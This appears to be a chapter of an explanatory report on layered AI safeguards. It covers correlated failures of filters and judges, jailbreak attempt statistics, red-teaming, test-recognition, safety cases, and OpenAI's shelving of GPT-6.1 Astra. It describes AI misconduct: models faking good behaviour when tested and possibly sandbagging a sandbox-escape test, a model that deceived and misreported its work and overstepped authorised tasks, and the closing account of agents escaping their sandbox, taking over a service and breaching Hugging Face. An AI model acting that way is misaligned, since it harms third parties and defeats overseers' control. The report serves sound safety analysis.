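For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula. If the layers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the same attempts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

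share past both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two layers have miss rates of 10% and 5% and their misses are independent (ρ = 0), both miss 0.5% of cases. A modest correlation of 0.2 raises this to 1.8%. The correlation can't exceed about 0.69 for these two rates, and at that point the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so the combined miss rate is still 5%.

The more layers there are, the more it matters whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

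### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63% for 1,000 attempts, but 2% if the provider closes the account after 20.

| Share of attempts that gets past the layers | Chance of success in 20 attempts | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
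| 1.07% (with the shared weakness) | 19% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.5% |

Restricting attempts and filtering requests make each other more effective. If the risk starts at 63%, making the filters ten times better cuts it to 9.5%, closing the account early cuts it to 2%, and doing both cuts it to 0.2%. The filters also provide much of the evidence for closing the account, since each blocked request counts against the user.

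The worked example for biological attacks required safeguards to defeat 95% of attackers' whole projects. If one success is enough to help the attacker, layers that let through 0.1% of attempts meet that target only if the attacker gets at most 51 attempts. With the shared weakness, the limit is four. Someone who can open 50 accounts and make 20 attempts with each is back to 1,000 attempts, so closing accounts does little without a good identity check.

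Bans and filters are awkward to test together, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing them separately. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks, and this sets the size of the penalty. The result is the total time an attacker would need, which the developer can compare with how long attackers are likely to keep trying.

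The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, which may be badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues reported in their 2025 update that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt independently had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 75% of the time. But the same result could come from a model on which attacks always succeed for half of the tasks and never for the rest, and then extra attempts would not raise the success rate. Testers can distinguish these cases by reporting how the success rate changes with the number of attempts.

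Closing accounts also does little against someone who buys a working jailbreak, since that person may never trigger an alarm. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys cheap jailbreaks on black markets, and retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours.

### Why layers fail together

Layers that share training data can fail at the same time for the same reason, which is called correlated failure. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, both learned from examples generated from the same list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A danger missing from that list could get past both.

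A guard may also be built on the same base model as the model it guards, and so share its blind spots. A probe is an extreme case because it reads the guarded model's activations. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of the prompts that an automated attack had adapted to it.

The same staff may write the threat model, choose which subjects the filter covers and design the tests. If they overlook a route to harm, every layer may leave it open and no test will reveal the gap. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, found a similar problem when it reviewed failures with a common cause. Human errors in procedures caused only a small percentage of these failures, but these errors usually had a greater impact because they often defeated the controls themselves.

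Finally, one setting can weaken several layers at once. Vetted access deliberately loosens both refusals and filters, so someone who steals a vetted account gets past the identity check and faces weaker versions of both. Layers can also be weaker when an attacker learns which one stopped him.

Using different teams or suppliers helps less than one might expect. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested software engineers' hope that programs written independently to the same specification would fail independently. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, recounts that 27 programmers each wrote a version of one program, which then went through a million automated tests. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence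 level.

AI judges, which are language models that evaluate other models' answers, have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, making ten judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

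More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Leading models from different providers were about as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

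Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models. Adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of three leading judges from different providers was slightly more accurate than the mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%). A developer should therefore not replace a good classifier with a poor one just for variety.

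These judges compared answers or classified sentences, and the panels decided by majority vote, whereas in a safety stack any one layer can usually block a request. The figures therefore can't be applied to weapons classifiers, but they are a good reason not to assume that a classifier from another company fails independently.

### Shared weaknesses in training methods

For unintended behaviour, much of the protection comes from how developers train the model, and some training methods may have the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail:

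- The method costs so much that developers are tempted to skip it.
- The model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Early in training, the model starts to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it.
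- The model carries the lessons of its safety training over to new situations in a dangerous way.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | A model rates the answers against written rules | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
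| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter the model's internal signals | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then trains on the results | 2 | 0 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest to use, but they share five weaknesses, so a developer that uses all three has much less protection than three independent methods would give. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since the only weakness they share in the table is dangerous generalisation. However, Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate. Scientist AI and iterated amplification, the two methods with a clear cost problem, have few other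 weaknesses.

The table records Dung and Mai's judgements and contains no measured failure rates. They call the analysis highly exploratory, and it isn't fully consistent. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, which could catch some of the failures that training doesn't prevent. The analysis is most useful as a list of questions to ask before counting another training method as an extra layer.

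### An experiment with seven layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak refusal training. They tested it with an automated attack that adapted to the safeguards and was aimed at obtaining 100 kinds of harmful answer. With no safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. One layer, a separate classifier, cut this to 3% on its own. All seven together cut it to 2%, but the difference between 3% and 2% is too small for the experiment to confirm.

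To see what the other six could do, the researchers removed the classifier:

| Estimate for the remaining six layers | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
| Counting only the requests that beat every layer in separate tests | 47% |
| Attacking the six layers together | 57% |
| Strongest single layer | 65% |

Multiplying the separate rates gives such a poor estimate here mainly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so the calculation counts them six times. The second estimate avoids that error but is still too optimistic. The pattern held on Llama-2, which refuses much more readily. The estimate from separate tests was that 1.3% of attacks would beat the six layers together, but 6.3% did. On Vicuna, the researchers also tested four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

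Apart from the design flaws the layers shared, some harmful answers were easier to get out of Vicuna than others, whichever safeguard was in place. This difference accounted for 71% of the correlation among the six layers. The researchers had suspected that the layers failed together because they all protected the same model, but their experiment could not establish this.

The full stack also refused more harmless requests than expected from testing each layer separately. On 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, at least one layer refused 60 in the separate tests, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. This can happen because some layers change the prompt or the way the model answers. On another set of harmless requests, chosen to provoke mistaken refusals, the full stack refused 398 of 400.

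Even the classifier's excellent result depended on the type of attack. A different kind of automated attack got past it 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

The experiment used small, old models, and several of the layers blocked almost nothing, so the layers in a commercial stack may combine much better. It still gives developers good reason to treat an estimate based on testing each layer separately as a best case until someone has attacked the whole stack.

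### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

A developer can test a component correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about overall risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it happens. The paper is about outside auditors, but a developer's own staff can make the same mistake.

Portfolio blindness means examining only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. A developer may also run research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers, each with different safeguards. A test of Anthropic's filters on public traffic could have given an accurate result while contractor traffic went unfiltered.

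Configuration drift occurs when the system changes after the test. The model's weights may stay the same while staff connect a new tool, relax a filter or send some requests to another model. Suppose staff in the three-layer example adjust the classifier to reduce false alarms, and its miss rate rises from 5% to 10%. Even if the layers fail independently, the share of attempts that gets through doubles to 0.2%.

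Non-compositional safety means that safe components don't necessarily make a safe system. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but help with its parts in separate chats, or carry them out as an agent using a series of tools. Conversely, strong controls can keep risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies. Connections between components can also fail. In Anthropic's 2025 classifier trial, the classifier correctly flagged an answer, but a software error let more of the text reach the user.

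In a boundary mismatch, the developer protects its public service well but leaves another way in, such as a poorly guarded internal system that holds the weights. Improving the public filters further would not block that other way in. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

### Deciding whether to add a layer

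Before adding a layer, a developer should ask which harmful attempts it would catch that the others miss, since the layer's overall accuracy is a poor guide. In this invented example, testers make 10,000 attempts against the three-layer stack with the shared weakness, and 107 get through. The developer can add either a second text classifier or a review of each account's whole history.

| | Second classifier | Account review |
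|---|---|---|
| Caught out of all 10,000 attempts | 9,500 | 4,000 |
| Caught out of the 107 that got through | 7 | 60 |
| Attempts that still get through | 100 | 47 |
| Extra harmless requests blocked, per 10 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |

When each is tested separately, the second classifier catches more than twice as much as the account review, but the stack already stops most of what it catches. The account review removes more than half of the remaining risk. Data filtering and circuit breaking complement each other in a similar way. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to attacks on its internal processing, with comparable performance on most other tests.

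To measure how much a new layer adds, the developer can run every layer on every test attempt, even after one layer has blocked it, and record all the results. These show which attempts get past more than one layer. Because the layers may affect one another, the developer then has to attack the complete stack with and without the new layer, using more than one kind of attack. If only 0.1% of attempts get through, 10,000 attempts leave about ten cases to study, so a careful comparison may need far more attempts.

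*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a model with and without a filter on requests. Without the filter, the model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts, or 73.2%. With it, the model answered 17, or 2.4%. The filter blocked 698, and the model refused only 5 of the 22 that got past it. The filter also blocked 24 harmless prompts, and the model refused three more. This is a large gain for a model with weak refusals, but a model that already refused nearly all of the 720 harmful prompts would have gained little.

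The developer should count the new layer's drawbacks in the same way, by looking at what the layer adds. If the existing layers already refuse a harmless request, nothing more is lost when the new layer refuses it too. The 10,000 extra refusals from the account review are a loss, and the developer has to weigh them against the attacks the review stops. The developer also has to count computing power, delay, staff time and any further intrusion into users' privacy.

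A layer that catches nothing the others miss may still be worth having as a backup. The developer can test this by switching off each of the other layers in turn and seeing what the backup catches. The developer must also make sure that the setting that turns off the main layer doesn't turn off the backup.

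## Testing the stack and arguing that it is enough

After choosing its layers and backups, a developer has to show that the complete stack meets the bar it set. For misuse, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides this work into five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand. It lists the safeguards, including measures that keep the others effective over time. It gathers evidence of how well they work, plans regular retests, and finally decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

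Writing the requirement first stops a developer from running its tests and then picking a requirement that the results happen to meet. The Institute also wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence. The steps don't cover theft of the weights, and the developer has to make its own argument for how much evidence is enough.

### Red teams, bounties and the price of a jailbreak

The easiest way to test the safeguards is to run a fixed collection of known attacks against them. A developer can repeat this test after every change, but the collection won't include new attacks, and the developer may have trained its safeguards on the ones it does include. In red-teaming, people look for new weaknesses, so the results depend on their skill and effort.

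Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that hires testers with a record of getting past safeguards and pays them large sums when they succeed. The developer gives them at least the information and resources a real attacker would have, and excludes people who own shares in the company. It also avoids training the safeguards on the testers' prompts, beyond the patching it would do in normal use, because the safeguards might otherwise learn to stop only these testers.

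Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests, and testers try to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and records how long the tester took. The results give a curve of help obtained against time spent. This is more useful than a pass or fail, which would treat a stack broken in ten minutes the same as one broken in 400 hours, even though only the second would deter many attackers.

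A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of weaknesses. It can draw in many more people than a red team and can continue after release, when new attacks appear. However, the developer learns only what people choose to report, and someone who finds a jailbreak may sell it to a criminal instead. The black-market price of jailbreaks is therefore also useful evidence. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice attacker has less than $30,000. If a working universal jailbreak sells for $500, a novice could buy one, so it hardly matters that the red team needed 400 hours to find one.

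### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts against the whole stack and all of them fail. The stack may still have a weakness that shows up too rarely for the testers to have seen it. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. For any large number n of attempts without a success, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 ÷ n.

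| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of success in 1,000 further attempts, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |

A clean run of 1,000 attempts therefore can't rule out that an attacker who makes another 1,000 will almost certainly get through.

The test is also hard to pass. A stack that lets through exactly 0.1% of attempts has only a 5% chance of blocking all 3,000. Letting through only 0.01% would raise that chance to about 74%. To be likely to pass, a developer therefore has to build a stack well above the standard it wants to demonstrate.

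This all assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers reworded each of 20 attacks 50 times, the 1,000 attempts may provide little more evidence than 20 would, and the upper limit rises to about 14%. Counting people instead of attempts can make more sense. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, none of about 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak, which implies that fewer than 1.6% of similar people, working equally hard, would find one. Among 10,000 such people, up to about 160 could still find one, and any of them could publish the method for everyone else.

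Counting hours gives a similar result. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newer classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers like these find them at a steady rate, that rate should be less than about one every 580 hours. Better attackers, such as the outside experts who broke an earlier version, could find one much faster.

The limit also holds only for attacks like those the testers tried. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a second kind of attack got past the classifier about six times as often as the first. Testers could not have discovered this by repeating the first attack, however many times they tried.

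### When the model recognises a test

The statistics also assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A capable model may notice that a company is invented or a task is too neat, and behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence, so the upper limit becomes:

3 ÷ (n × (1 − r))

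If the model recognises 90% of 1,000 clean tests as tests (r = 90%), the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises every test, the developer learns nothing about how it behaves in use.

Measuring r is difficult because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which this blocks further progress. This is sensible, but a low count is reassuring only if the model's written reasoning is informative, and OpenAI has found Astra's reasoning less informative than its predecessor's. Developers can also replay real tasks, which contain fewer clues that they are tests, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding work.

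The problem is most serious for unintended behaviour. In a misuse test, a person is trying to extract harmful help, and separate classifiers provide much of the protection. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons not to worry about faked good behaviour in their case. A model would need hidden aims that involved helping novice attackers, and models in 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first reason still seems good, but the second is much weaker now. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point to the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face incident.

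One response is to rely more on layers that work regardless of the model's intentions, such as sandboxes. But developers increasingly use models to test those layers too. If OpenAI asked a model to escape a sandbox and the model deliberately underperformed, the sandbox would seem more secure than it is.

### A safety case for one misuse risk

A safety case combines evidence of this kind into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for AI misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. If the model can do it, the developer must instead argue, in a control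 case, that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

The following control case is a simplified version of the one by Clymer and colleagues, using the limit from the earlier worked example. Its main claim is that a hosted model, with its safeguards, adds at most one successful biological attack by a lone novice per 1,000 years.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests cover the help a novice would need | Specialists wrote them from the threat model | The specialists may have missed a route |
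| The testers are at least as able and determined as a novice | Their records, pay, time and resources | Real users may share discoveries |
| The tested stack is no stronger than the one in use | A comparison of the two configurations | Staff may change the stack after the test |
| The model behaves in use as it did in the test | Replayed real tasks and checks for recognition of tests | The model may hide that it recognised a test |
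| The safeguards take long enough to beat that 95% of novices get no useful help (weakest step) | The testers' time curves and experts' estimates of attackers' patience | Nobody has measured that patience |
| The developer will fix new weaknesses before the risk passes the limit | A continuing bounty and a deadline for repairs | Some harms happen too quickly |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written procedures and checks of coverage | Staff may leave a gap by mistake |

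The weakest step turns the testers' hours into an estimate of risk. In the model that Clymer and colleagues propose, the safeguards don't change what a novice can eventually achieve with the AI's help, but they make it take longer. If E is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards, then:

chance of success after t + E days with safeguards = chance after t days without them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 60 days with an unguarded model, and the red-team results imply that getting past the safeguards takes another 120. For simplicity, assume that anyone who gives up before day 180 gets no useful help. If 5% of novices would persist that long, the safeguards defeat 95% of attempts and just meet the target. If 15% would persist, the model adds 0.003 attacks a year, three times the limit, even though the test results are the same.

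Red-teaming can't show how patient real attackers are. Clymer and colleagues rely on "expert assessment" to estimate this, and acknowledge that their model is a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Expert estimates can be very wrong. The experts Hong and colleagues surveyed expected about five times as many people in the AI group to complete the core tasks as actually did. That error overstated the danger, but the next one could understate it. A developer should at least publish the range of estimates and show whether any estimate in that range would change its decision.

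The claim about repairs depends on the type of harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month deadline for repairs was short enough. They leave open what to do about harms that take only days. An open-weight developer can't make this claim because it can't repair downloaded copies.

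Their evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is also weak. They cite the developer's commitments and say that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. But a gap can also arise inside the company, as when contractor traffic at Anthropic went unfiltered. Daily counts of the traffic that reaches each filter would be better evidence.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this safety case as one of several possible approaches. The safety case's main advantage over a list of test results is that a critic can see which step to dispute.

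### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the method behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release, and their main argument is often that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

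This objection is partly fair to Clymer and colleagues. Their case continues after release, because the developer keeps testing and repairing the safeguards, but it takes the finished model as given. A safety engineer would first try to eliminate the hazard, for instance by asking whether the model needs detailed knowledge of pathogens at all, and would use filters only for the hazard that remains. A case that followed this approach would have to explain why the developer did or didn't remove hazardous material from its training data.

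Another objection is that some AI safety cases cover only catastrophes, defined in one influential paper as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only when it could do that much harm. A developer that ignores smaller failures may miss early signs of a larger one.

They also criticise cases that place evidence directly under a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. This criticism applies to Clymer and colleagues wherever they support a claim only with "expert assessment". The danger is what engineers call paper safety, in which a company produces a document to justify a decision it has already made. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is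 a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

Their alternative is still a sketch. It traces two hazards, weapons knowledge and deceptive behaviour, through development, release and later monitoring, but takes its evidence from published studies instead of one real system. They also expect many of engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, and note that the field lacks the standards that other industries derive their safety requirements from. So they make a good case for starting earlier, but haven't shown that the result would lead to better decisions.

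### Safety cases before large training runs

Developers have begun to make the case for safety earlier. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, and it can be dangerous during this stage, before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

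The documentation would cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the developer contains the model, and how it monitors the run. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, another staff member would then write a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run. If someone found a new flaw that might invalidate the safety case, the company would activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

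The dissent report is probably the best protection against paper safety, since its author's job is to find fault. But in that account, the author and the reviewers all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. OpenAI would give auditors enough access to check the case, which could help if the auditors are free to publish what they find.

The proposal also makes pausing depend less on someone's judgement in the moment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Under the September guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a system that OpenAI has since built to stop further output from research workloads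 within 35 seconds of a command.

These guidelines answer only part of the engineers' criticism, because they cover reinforcement learning but not pretraining or release. Clymer and colleagues do cover release, though not training. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before it could be released to the public. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that even fully implementing the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than existing practice.

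### What a customer can do with a developer's safety case

A business that builds on a model also has to decide whether its own product is safe. Barrett and colleagues tested whether a developer's safety case would help. For 12 weeks, a team of four played the staff of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to write its software with a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The team tried to build on a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims).

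The safety case was of little use to them, for three reasons. It covered use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It also dealt only with severe harm, which earlier reviewers had taken to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Finally, Google DeepMind and the reviewers had identified objections that remained unanswered. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the apparent inability case was a control case, because it depended on Google's staff and systems.

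This was a role-play with one invented company and one safety case, so it doesn't show how often real customers have the same trouble. In fairness to Google DeepMind, it wrote the case for its own use, not for customers. A stronger, more general argument is that suppliers of safety-critical parts in other industries state the conditions under which a part is safe, so the buyer knows what it still has to do. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, and also to provide known types of failure and test results for a specific version of the model.

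A developer can state the conditions its tests assumed without foreseeing every use of a general-purpose model. If it is concerned that a list of failures would help attackers, it could share the sensitive details with customers in confidence.

Barrett and colleagues also worry that AI can now write a convincing safety case that nobody has properly understood. They suggest asking the decision-maker to explain the argument without AI help and predict how it would change if one piece of evidence were weaker. They have designed such tests but haven't yet tried them.

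### Release, release with limits, or hold back

RobotCorp's team eventually changed the decision and recommended paying for better controls and more evidence instead of approving the coding agent. A developer whose safety case falls short has similar options, and should write down in advance what would change its mind.

| Decision | When the evidence supports it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
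| Release | The risk stays below the limit for all users, with a margin for error | A cheap universal jailbreak, a gap in coverage, or new tools that make the model more dangerous |
| Release with limits | The risk stays below the limit only for certain users or uses | Misuse by approved users would justify tighter limits, and stronger safeguards could justify wider access |
| Hold back | No practical limits reduce the risk enough, or the evidence is too thin to tell | Changes to the model or its safeguards, followed by success in new tests |

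OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with limits, but on 28 September 2026 it shelved the intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less prone to "laziness" on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits.

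Vetting users would have done little to solve this problem, because it was unintended behaviour rather than misuse. OpenAI could perhaps have released a version with fewer tools, but Astra's main purpose was to complete long tasks with little help.

The decision shows that poor results on safety tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers badly wanted. Thezvi recounts that Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI also had a replacement on the market that was less than a month old, so it had less to lose by waiting.

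OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later GPT-6 models. To reverse the decision properly, it would need new tests as well as a new version. If OpenAI kept adjusting the model until it passed the old tests, the model might learn only to pass those tests. A version could also pass by chance. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test with a 95% confidence level. If a developer tests 14 such versions independently, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass.

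Developers can hold back training as well as release. In August, OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Small runs are a reasonable way to get evidence at lower risk, but they can miss abilities that appear only at full scale, so the developer has to keep testing during the large run. In September, after another incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

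These pauses put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors carry on. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that it must make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every company should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models cross an agreed capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and make the first one depend mainly on how well the developer can monitor the model. Their proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the rule. OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores as a starting point, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

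## When precautions proved insufficient: the incidents of 2026

A developer may believe its precautions are sufficient and learn otherwise only from an accident. This happened to OpenAI in July 2026, when agents it was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

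OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds Hugging Face's account that the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

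### From the first warning to disclosure

The dates below come from OpenAI's report, except for the end of the attack, which Dubach, a blogger, takes from Hugging Face's account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | An agent with an impossible training task tries to reach the internet and fails. Others start leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through that service. At about this time, an internal team notices messages and disallowed internet access. |
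| 26–27 June | Agents take administrator control of the service. A security alert leads staff to the message board, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The service fails under the agents' activity. Staff discover the takeover, rebuild the service and resume cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July. |
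| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the agents, and then to Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company contained the intrusion and went to the police without knowing who was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could tell the attacker was an AI agent system but not which model powered it, even after reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events.

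OpenAI's alert on 19 July came six days after the attack had ended and concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI itself. The companies linked these agents to the attack when OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The alert on 27 June is the most telling, because the detection worked. Staff traced the activity to the right test and found the message board, but let the test continue. On 5 July, they repaired an internal service after finding that agents had taken it over. They seem to have treated this mainly as a software fault, when it was also evidence of what the agents would do. About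 a day after the tests resumed, agents had found another way out through the same service.

### The layers that were missing

OpenAI switches off some safeguards when it tests a model's hacking ability, because a classifier that blocks hacking would hide what the model can do. The agents therefore ran without the cyber classifiers, without the instructions that customers' models receive, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them. The remaining safeguards were the models' own training, the sandbox and its network limits, and ordinary security monitoring.

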